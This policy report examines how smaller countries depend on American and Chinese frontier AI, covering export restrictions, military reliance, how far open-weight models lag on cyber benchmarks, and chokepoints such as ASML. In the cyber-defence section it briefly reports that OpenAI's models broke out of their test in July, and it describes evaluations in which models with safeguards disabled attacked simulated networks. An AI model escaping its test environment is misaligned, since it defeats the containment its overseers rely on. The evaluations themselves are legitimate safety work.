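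The evidence justifies preparing for interruptions of several weeks to commercial models, and for getting access to models with dangerous abilities later than Americans do. The evidence is much weaker for a long, complete embargo on allies, which has not happened. Switching to Chinese suppliers would not remove the risk. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* describes meetings at which China's commerce ministry and technology companies considered restricting exports of their best models.

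### GPS and Galileo

European governments faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. The American military deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, which could throw off a receiver's position by about 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, but the Europeans still went ahead with their own system, Galileo.

The Pentagon objected that Galileo's signals could interfere with its plans for GPS. Europe got its own system, but under a 2004 agreement it changed Galileo's signal so that American forces could jam it in a war zone without jamming their own military GPS signal.

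Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, began providing services in 2016 and failed for about six days in July 2019. Receivers that could also use GPS kept working. Galileo's independence did not guarantee that it would be reliable, and users were safest when they had two suppliers. A hospital would likewise be safest if it could use either an American AI model or one running on its own machines.

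Countries that share an AI project can lose access to it, just as they can lose access to an American system. Britain contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, while it was a member of the EU. After it voted to leave, the EU would not give it full access to the encrypted service for governments and armed forces, and Britain abandoned its plans to use Galileo for defence.

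Relying on an AI model also gives the supplier more control than relying on GPS does. An AI company can close a single customer's account, and it sees that customer's questions. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone and receivers send nothing back, so the United States cannot use the satellites to see who is using the open signal, or turn it off for one country's hospitals while leaving their neighbours' receivers working.

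### Military dependence

Losing access is most serious for armed forces. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that European allies were demanding access to Mythos in July while developing their own AI for defence. NATO already depends on American AI to some extent, having bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir in 2025. The software combines battlefield information and uses AI to help commanders understand it and choose targets.

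The table shows what might happen if an army relied on a foreign model that the supplier hosted. The examples are illustrative because armed forces publish little about how they would cope.

| Military use | What the model does | If the supplier withdraws it | What the supplier could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Picks out vehicles in drone video and ranks them for an officer to review | Staff find targets more slowly, perhaps in the middle of a battle | What the army intends to attack |
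| Intelligence | Translates intercepted messages and compares satellite images | Unread material piles up within hours | What the country knows and whom it is watching |
| Command | Drafts orders and tracks fuel, ammunition and units | Headquarters goes back to maps, radio and spreadsheets, if staff have practised | The army's plans and shortages |

The nearest precedent is from March 2025, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. It also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government programme. Washington restored both after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire. The case shows that a supplier may use military information as leverage during a war, though it does not show how Washington would treat a NATO member, because Ukraine has no defence treaty with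 the United States. A week without AI would be more serious for an army, which may lose soldiers and territory in that time, than for a bank, which can catch up on its work afterwards.

A supplier can also make a model less useful without withdrawing it. Anthropic says the filter it added to Fable 5 during the dispute blocks harmless requests in routine programming more often. Anthropic sends those requests to an older model and notifies the user. A military cyber unit could find that Fable 5 no longer did work it had done the week before. An update to a targeting model might change which vehicles it recognised, and nobody would notice unless the army tested each new version.

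Armed forces may also disagree with a developer about permitted uses. Business Standard reports that Anthropic tried to restrict the Pentagon's use of its models on ethical grounds. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and the dispute is still in court. In June a presidential directive required American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A small ally has much less power than the Pentagon to settle such a dispute on its own terms.

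Relying on shared command software could also lead to entrapment. If several allies put their radar and drone data into an American system, the United States could use that system to plan strikes that one of them opposes. That country could withhold its data, but if its air defence relied on the same system, leaving might weaken its protection. This risk is plausible, but no government has publicly described such a case.

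Relying on an ally's AI is less risky for a country that already expects to fight alongside that ally. Estonia would already rely on American forces, satellites and weapons in a war with Russia, so using an American AI model makes it only somewhat more dependent. The danger is greater when the two countries' interests differ. European governments might want to help Ukraine in ways that Washington opposes, and President Trump's demands for Greenland have put the United States directly at odds with Denmark, a NATO ally that has sovereignty over the island.

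An army can reduce these risks by running a licensed model on its own isolated network, where the supplier cannot see the army's questions or switch the model off remotely. The army still needs the supplier's agreement to get the model's weights and later updates, and the American government could forbid the transfer. An older system that officers regularly use in exercises would be a cheaper but slower safeguard.

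### What would make a guarantee credible

Friendly declarations are poor evidence that an ally will keep supplying AI. In late June 2026 the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Axios notes that they did so while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models.

Better evidence would come from actions that cost the supplier something or limit its freedom to change its mind:

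- Congress could set standards for restricting a model, as Rozenshtein recommends. Allies would benefit most if the law also required advance notice and protected hospitals and other essential services.
- After the next security scare, allied organisations could regain access on the same day as comparable American ones.
- The United States could keep supplying a country during a serious dispute over trade or defence. Continued supply while relations are good reveals very little.
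- A developer could agree to compensate foreign customers if it withdrew a model, even on government orders. This would not keep the service running, but it would give the company a financial reason to resist such orders.
- The supplier could give up some of its technical means of control, for example by letting an ally keep the weights and the chips to run them in its own data centre.

GPS is an example of the last kind of evidence. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the equipment to blur the civilian signal. Later presidents could have reversed Clinton's 2000 decision to stop the blurring, but they could not blur the signal from satellites that lacked the equipment.

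The lawsuit over the June order could also help allies if the court decides that using a model over the internet is not an export. Congress could undo that protection by passing the bill on remote access. The reversal over British testing is encouraging, but it only restored what the AI Security Institute had before September, and the White House could make the same request about the next model.

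## How much does a country lose by staying behind the frontier?

A government that cannot count on uninterrupted access to American models needs a substitute, usually an open-weight model, which anyone can download. How much it loses by switching depends on the frontier premium, the added value of using the most capable models. If the premium is small, the country's hospitals and ministries can manage well with the substitute, but if it is large, losing access to American models for a few months could leave the country poorer or easier to attack.

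### The Carnegie matrix

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that a middle power should choose its strategy based on both the frontier premium and the speed of progress at the frontier. Each can be high or low, which gives four possible worlds.

In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, because performance depends on huge amounts of compute. Developers have also learned to prevent distillation, in which a weaker model trains on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps enforcing its chip controls, so the gap between American and Chinese systems grows. Security agencies also push to limit who can use the best models. Some middle powers may do best by holding a position in the supply chain that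 makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

The names of the other three worlds, "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die" and "Tiered Access", suggest their places in the table. The last column applies the matrix to the Netherlands. Its advice for Chokepoint World follows the Carnegie article, and its advice for the other three is inferred from the two variables.

| World | Progress | Frontier premium | What the Netherlands might put first |
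|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Helping hospitals, farms and ports use cheap models well, since rivals can get much the same AI |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Changing jobs, training and cyber defences quickly, since foreign competitors and criminals also get powerful AI cheaply |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiating frontier access for the few bodies that need it, such as the cyber security agency, and running open-weight models elsewhere |
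| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Using ASML's place in chip-making to secure access before the gap grows |

Suppose the Dutch government is deciding whether to build a data centre that runs open-weight models for public bodies. In the Adopt for Advantage scenario, the centre could do nearly all of the government's AI work for years. In Transform or Die, it would need a new model every few months, and the hardest part would be finding staff to reorganise a ministry around each one. In Tiered Access, it would keep routine services going during a dispute with Washington, but cyber defenders would still want a foreign model. In Chokepoint World, it would cover the same routine work but fall further behind every month, and ministers might wish they had spent the money on chip-making research.

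A government has to decide what to do before it knows how fast AI will progress or how hard that progress will be to copy, and both may change. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend looking for leverage in the supply chain, which they consider valuable in almost every future, and otherwise gathering information and keeping options open. They also point out that speed and difficulty of copying are linked, since progress that depends on ever more compute may be both fast and hard to copy.

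Arithmetic links them too. British government testers found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated cyberattack as its counterpart 18 months earlier, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If performance grows sixfold every 18 months, the leader's advantage over a model that is some months behind is:

```
advantage = 6^(months behind / 18)

3 months:   6^(3/18)  = 1.35
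7 months:   6^(7/18)  = 2.0
14 months:  6^(14/18) = 4.0
```

A model seven months behind would complete half as many steps as the leader. If progress were half as fast, it would complete about 70% as many with the same lag. A country that stays the same number of months behind can therefore lose more each year as progress accelerates. Sixfold growth cannot continue on any one test, since models eventually complete every step, and it is weak evidence about tasks that older models already do well.

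### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, a model tries to progress from triggering it to running its own code on the target, which would let an attacker take control of the target.

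CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20.

The second test used the simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5.

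An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%, which is roughly the strongest model's success rate in a single attempt. Repetition would help less if a network's defenders noticed the first few failures. It might not help at all with the browser flaws, where Kimi K3 never reached the final stage.

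CAISI calls the results preliminary. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, so a criminal with a normal account would get less help from those models than the testers did. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it included a deliberate route to the target. This made attacks easier for every model, so it affects predictions of real attacks more than comparisons between models.

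### Three months behind or seven?

Researchers estimate how many months open models trail closed ones by finding the date when closed models first performed as well as today's best open model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for the open models AISI tested through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber tests and found that the newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

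In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which cover a wide range of abilities.

These estimates can both be right. American developers' models recently made unusually large gains in hacking ability, and AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the biggest jumps it has seen. Moonshot, by contrast, deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A general index would probably place Kimi K3.1 Pro closer to the frontier than a cyber index would. Moonshot also announced the model after Epoch AI had published its estimate. And Raschka's comparison leaves out closed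 models that developers offer only to selected customers, including some of the best at hacking.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every model with the same benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. On an old test that most models have nearly mastered, a weaker model can appear as capable as the leading one. A new test may exaggerate the gap if only the leading developers have trained for that kind of task.

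A short lag can also mean a large difference in performance. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, scored 65. For someone choosing a model today, that 18-point gap matters more than how recently the leading models scored 47.

Other tests suggest a smaller gap, even in hacking. The testing company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report in WIRED. DeepSeek fell further behind in the harder scenario, where it met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model met 27. Each attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with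 OpenAI's model.

Current evidence suggests that open models are roughly three to seven months behind the frontier, and for cyber security it is safer to assume a gap in the upper part of that range. For general work, the premium looks fairly small and progress is fast, which is closest to Transform or Die in the matrix. Cyber security is nearer to Chokepoint World.

### Will the gap last?

oiip describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models are repeatedly pulled back to within months of the leaders. Much of that pull comes from the leaders themselves. Chinese developers learn from American models' answers, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and rent or smuggle American chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the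 United States so closely. At the sixfold growth rate above, doubling the lag in this way would double the leader's advantage from about two to about four.

The United States is already making the frontier harder to follow. The government has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to about nine months as a result, but forecasts of this kind have a poor record. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* finds China's best models only about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power.

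Safety measures in the United States could also affect the supply of open-weight models. If American companies held new models back for another six months of testing, Chinese developers could not learn from them during that time. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve or widen the true gap. A dependent state that supports international limits on frontier AI should therefore expect better open-weight models to arrive later.

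### Ordinary public services

Stanford FSI argues that the success of national AI plans may depend on deciding which uses need frontier AI and which can rely on "good enough" AI, a question few governments have settled. One way to sort these uses is to ask whether a task would get harder if someone else had a better model.

Most public services would lose little by using models behind the frontier. When a newer model comes out, an older one can still transcribe a doctor's consultation or answer letters for a Dutch tax office as well as it did before. Cloutier and colleagues judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and office-style tasks that earned Anthropic most of its revenue. If an open model reaches the level of performance a service needs, a frontier model adds almost nothing to that service.

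A lag can still harm patients. If a country of Britain's size got a tool like the British chest X-ray AI six months late, about 2,400 patients with suspected lung cancer would wait longer for an answer, based on the Treasury's figures. But a health service that takes three years to adopt any new tool could prevent much more of this harm by adopting tools faster than by getting the newest model.

Export industries fall between public services and cyber defence in how much they lose by staying behind the frontier. Leicht's parts manufacturer could lose orders to a rival with a better model, but only if that model makes the rival's parts better or cheaper. Leicht argues in AI Frontiers that when AI's value is mainly economic, a country benefits from a lead only by spreading the technology through its economy, which takes time that followers can use to catch up.

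### Cyber defence and the lost head start

In cyber security, a model only a few months behind the frontier can fail at attacks that the newest models complete. On 1 December 2026 AISI published tests in which AI models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated research company whose network has strong protections and no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June, failed every time. A typical successful run with the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168.

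The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion, and the software lacked patches issued since September. A badly configured router also gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the results weaken Woodward and Rogoyski's view, from earlier in the year, that AI does not yet give attackers a way into systems with sound basic security.

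For a defender, the important gap is between its own model and the attacker's. A criminal gang that uses GLM-5.3 has no advantage in models over a hospital that also uses it. But a country that relies on open models loses a head start, because it gets each new ability on the same day as the criminals. AISI describes the lag of open models as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model of similar ability. It estimates this head start at four to seven months.

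Some evidence suggests that a head start is valuable. A post reproduced by Mediafax describes a study of 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview in April. They disclosed about 120% more software flaws than expected, based on the record of 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not use it. The gain was only about 40% when the study compared them with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which may have been improving anyway, and the number of disclosed flaws does not measure how many attacks the firms prevented.

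Countries without access share in this benefit when the firms repair software that everyone uses, but only once the repairs reach their computers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested what an attacker could do in the meantime. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before most users receive the update. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, worked out from those fixes which flaws they repaired and built working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. As well-equipped defenders fix more flaws in public, they therefore also give attackers more information to use against anyone who updates late.

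This matters most to defenders with few resources. A district hospital with two computer technicians would gain little from a frontier model, because it has nobody to run one or to act on 200 newly discovered flaws. The hospital depends on automatic updates, and on a national cyber agency that gets access to frontier models early enough to warn it before an open model can find the same kind of flaws.

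An open model is still useful to a capable defender. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the intrusion, The Decoder reports. AISI found that open models also cost much less to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. A country testing its own networks could run the cheapest model dozens of times for the price of one Opus run, which would help it find the ordinary weaknesses that less skilled attackers look for.

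Armed forces also have to keep up with an opponent, but few face the United States. oiip cites a 2024 study of the Maven system in which a targeting team of 20 people matched the work of about 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. The AI in that study was far weaker than today's open models, so an army can gain a great deal without the newest models. How much it needs beyond that depends on its likely enemy. Russia has no frontier developer. If its forces have to rely on Chinese open models, Estonia could match them by using the same models, and any access to American models would give it an advantage. An ally facing China would need more than those open models.

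### Threats to the supply of open models

A country can fall back on open models only if somebody keeps publishing good ones. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this option both more capable and more vulnerable to political decisions than people commonly assume. For example, the US government was reportedly considering restrictions in July on Chinese open-weight models, which could stop American cloud companies from hosting them. That would cut off a ministry that relied on one of these models and had no copy of its own.

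Using Chinese AI could also damage relations with the United States. Kazakhstan joined both the American-led Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation within a few weeks. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that the State Department has since said countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while taking a substantial part in initiatives that advance a rival vision. Downloading a model is different from joining an organisation, and many American companies use Chinese models. But a government that wants access to restricted American models would be wise to ask how Washington views its use of Chinese ones.

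China could restrict supply too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so models that countries have already downloaded appear safe. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, but a licensing office could still delay or refuse the release of a future model it considered too capable.

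Developers may also stop publishing their models for their own reasons. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and it is hard to make money from a product that anyone can copy. Developers can also keep publishing but limit an ability that some users want, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. This makes the model less useful to criminals, but also to a small country's security agency that wants to test its own defences.

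Even a good open model needs chips to run on, and most of these come from American companies. A government that loses access to American models in a dispute may therefore also have trouble buying the chips to run an open model instead, unless it bought them beforehand.

If a country could get no new models, it could go on using a stored one to transcribe consultations and sort letters for years, because those tasks would change little. A cyber defence team could not rely on it for nearly as long. A model that was six months behind the frontier when supply ended would be 18 months behind a year later. At the growth rate the British testers measured, attackers with frontier models would then have a sixfold advantage.

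## Do smaller countries have leverage over the United States and China?

Smaller countries have leverage to bargain for access to frontier AI, or to press for limits on it, only if the United States or China has something important to lose. Marks argues in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* that both powers need supply chains full of chokepoints, and that no single state can control them all. Matan Chorev of RAND is less hopeful in *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, an interview in Homeland Security News Wire. He suggests that the two powers will still need foreign resources and markets, but that AI will frustrate other countries' attempts to become more independent.

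Owning something that others need does not by itself change what they do. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, defines leverage as the ability to alter or constrain a leading power's decisions. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, sets three conditions for it:

- The leading power cannot easily replace what the smaller country supplies.
- Losing the supply would cost the leading power more than it would cost the smaller country.
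- The smaller country can withstand retaliation, including in areas such as finance and defence, for long enough to matter.

### Six possible sources of leverage

| Source | How soon could others replace it? | Who controls its use? | Has anyone used it on the United States or China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography (Netherlands) | Not soon for the most advanced machines | ASML and the Dutch government, but Washington can impose its own rules | On China, under American pressure |
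| Chip fabrication (Taiwan) | Over several years, as factories open elsewhere | TSMC and Taiwan's government, which relies on American arms | On China, when Taiwan restricted exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in 2025 |
| Memory (South Korea) | Partly already, since the American company Micron makes it too | Samsung and SK Hynix, within American export rules | No public case |
| Materials and tools (Japan) | Over several years, and faster if Japan cuts supply | Japanese companies and their government | On China in 2023, alongside the United States |
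| Energy and capital (Gulf states, Norway) | Within a year or two, if developers build elsewhere | Governments, state funds and energy companies | As an offer, but not as a threat |
| Market and regulation (EU) | Nobody can replace the market, but developers can delay products there | The European Commission and member states | On American developers, through European law |

Taiwan comes closest to meeting the first condition, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors. But stopping exports would wreck Taiwan's own economy and anger the United States, which arms it against China. TSMC is also moving some production abroad, and in March 2025 it raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. That September, Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, but suspended them within days. It would probably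 find restrictions on the United States even harder to sustain.

South Korea's position is strong while memory chips are scarce and expensive, but the United States already limits where Korean companies can sell them. In December 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory that foreign companies make with American technology.

A chokepoint can also lose value when its owner uses it, as Japan found when its 2019 restrictions led South Korea to develop local suppliers. China is also developing local suppliers of chip-making tools. Local companies' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. A complete break with China would be very expensive for Japan, since Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue there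 than ASML does.

Chatham House says affordable energy can raise a middle power's standing. The Gulf states and Norway can offer it in compute-for-access deals, but developers have other sites. Capital is even easier to replace. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in most large American technology companies. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules after the finance minister warned that they might force it to sell some of those shares. Norway cared more about keeping the investments than about using them to apply pressure.

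The EU's market is large enough to matter to every developer. But European companies and hospitals would also suffer if a developer withheld a model, so a threat to exclude American AI meets the second condition only if Europe has good substitutes.

### The Dutch export controls

ASML should be the strongest example of a smaller country's leverage. Chatham House uses it to illustrate how a country can gain influence by specialising in one part of the supply chain. ASML makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. It also dominates the market for an older type, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, where its only competitor is Nikon of Japan.

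In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, as IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) recounts. Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead, and the argument moved to those:

- In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chip-making tools to China.
- In January 2023 the American and Dutch governments made an unpublished deal to limit DUV exports.
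- In June 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's most advanced DUV immersion machines.
- In October 2023 the United States imposed its own licences on some less advanced ASML machines if they contained any American parts and the buyer would use them to make advanced chips.
- In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted matching rules, which returned the licensing decisions to The Hague.

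The Netherlands seems to have had some leverage. Alan Estevez, an American official, described the 2022 restrictions on American companies as a "down payment" that showed allies the United States would also make sacrifices. The Dutch government also let ASML keep shipping some machines until January 2024, and China's share of the company's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both countries and found a different explanation. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chip production, and the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. When American officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch revoked some of the licences. Washington could have imposed its own rules on ASML from the start, but former officials said it held back mainly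 to preserve alliances. Some also feared that foreign companies would stop using American parts. None mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation.

The Dutch government gave a different official explanation for taking over the licensing in 2024. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said it was acting for the country's own security, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. Dutch officials may well have shared some American concerns about China, but the former officials Dylan interviewed generally thought the Netherlands would not have acted when it did without American pressure.

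The Dutch never threatened to withhold EUV machines, so the interviews cannot show what would have happened if they had. Officials may also be reluctant to admit that they feared an ally. Still, there are good reasons to doubt such a threat. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for EUV machines, and ASML has a large research centre in Connecticut. The Netherlands could seriously harm American chip companies only by ruining its own most valuable one, and it would still rely on the United States for defence.

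The Netherlands has stronger short-term leverage over China. Without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would start producing fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). But China can retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China. Carmakers warned of stoppages, and the Dutch suspended their order in November, so the Netherlands did not meet the third condition.

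The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would end most sales of DUV machines to China and the servicing of those already there, so the Netherlands would no longer decide even whether to allow maintenance. If allies did not adopt matching rules, the United States would take enforcement action against their companies. IO+ reports that the original bill gave allies 150 days, while Hindustan Times reported in December that the deadline was eight months. ASML's finance chief estimated that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15%.

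The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026. Congressional leaders nevertheless agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The next day the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a letter to Congress, which The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) describes as a direct appeal. Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports that Jetten would not say whether the government might use ASML's position to apply pressure, but that he ruled nothing out. If the bill becomes law unchanged, that will be strong evidence that owning a chokepoint does not protect a country unwilling to use it.

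### Why coalitions break up

Countries could combine their chokepoints so that retaliating against any one of them would hurt the retaliating country more. In Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, the investor Anirudh Suri suggests a partnership of India, France and Japan that could threaten to switch to open-weight models or demand technology in return for access to their markets. Suri admits that members would be tempted to seek separate deals, as countries did over American tariffs.

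A simple game shows the problem. Suppose the Netherlands and Japan both want guaranteed access to American models in return for cooperating on chip tools. Each can hold out for a joint agreement or make a separate deal. The first number in each cell is the Dutch payoff and the second is the Japanese one:

| | Japan holds out | Japan deals separately |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands holds out** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
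| **Netherlands deals separately** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Japan holds out, the Netherlands gets 4 by dealing separately and 3 by holding out. If Japan deals separately, the Netherlands gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by holding out. The Netherlands therefore does better with a separate deal whatever Japan does, and the same is true for Japan. As a result, both deal separately and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held out.

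Repeated dealings can change this, because a country that breaks ranks loses its partner's cooperation later. Let p be the chance that there is another round of bargaining after each one, and suppose that one separate deal ends cooperation for good:

```
always hold out:         3 / (1 − p)
deal separately now:     4 + p / (1 − p)

holding out is at least as good when p ≥ 1/3
```

That condition is not demanding, but Washington can make it harder to meet by offering more for a separate deal. If it raised its offer from 4 to 7, p would have to be at least two-thirds. Leicht writes in AI Frontiers that great powers may offer exclusive access to AI in return for a country's resources or manufacturing capacity, and such an offer could split a coalition. Leicht also advises middle powers to bargain as early as possible because their terms will worsen as AI grows more important. If everyone believes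 that, the first round matters most and countries have less fear of losing later cooperation.

A binding commitment works even in a single round. If dealing separately carried a penalty of more than 1, a country would do better to hold out whatever its partner did. Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* proposes agreements that would commit members to respond together to economic coercion, much as NATO members promise to defend one another. But it is hard to find someone to enforce the penalty against a government that has just gained Washington's favour.

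Shared procurement, in which members promise to buy one another's AI products, could be self-enforcing. A country that left would lose its partners' orders, so it would do better to stay if those orders were worth more than the 1 it would gain by leaving. This works only if the orders depend on staying. If the partners instead built a shared data centre that raised an abandoned country's payoff from 0 to 2, each would have less reason to fear the other's separate deal, but would still gain by making one first.

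The game also assumes that holding out together works. If the United States could impose its rules on both countries' companies, as it did with some ASML machines, a joint refusal might give each country a payoff of only 0.5. Both would then do better by making separate deals than by holding out together.

### Carney's appeal and Rachman's doubts

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known case for such coalitions at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, urging middle powers to act together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He was speaking about economic coercion in general, but ECFR applies the argument to AI, citing American demands on Britain for trade and regulatory concessions as a warning.

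Nine months later, Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* judged the response to Carney patchy. Its best example of success was Greenland. European governments backed Denmark and prepared trade measures, financial markets reacted badly, and President Trump dropped his demand to own Greenland in favour of a stronger security pact. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, also refused to retract a statement about defending Taiwan, even though China restricted sales of critical minerals. But India, Brazil and South Africa see little reason to follow Canada, and many developing countries have long regarded the United States as a bully and do not miss the old order.

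The columnist Gideon Rachman is more sceptical. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

The ASML record supports Rachman's point about dependence, but the Greenland dispute shows that dependent countries can still resist a particular demand. Greenland was a favourable case because Denmark's partners agreed on what they wanted to prevent and had little to gain from a separate deal. Access to AI is different because the United States can give it to one ally and withhold it from another.

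### What twenty jurisdictions have written into law

Regulation is the only source of leverage that many governments have already tried to use on AI developers. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 19 middle powers and the EU up to 30 July 2026. They read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, and recorded each provision on assessing systemic risks, evaluating AI, prohibiting particular uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a thorough search found nothing, and asked outside experts to check the results.

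Only 22% of the 382 relevant provisions found in 101 documents were in binding law. The EU and Brazil had more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions had none. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Eleven jurisdictions had set up an AI safety institute or similar body, but only the EU's AI Office could act on evaluation results. Ninety prohibitions covered how people use AI, and only 24 covered what a system can do. A government can check a model's abilities before release, but it can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it.

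The sample is not representative, the study leaves out defence, and its framework draws partly on EU law, which helps the EU score well. The study records what documents require, not what people do. An expert told the researchers that Japanese companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan may have more influence than its lack of binding rules suggests.

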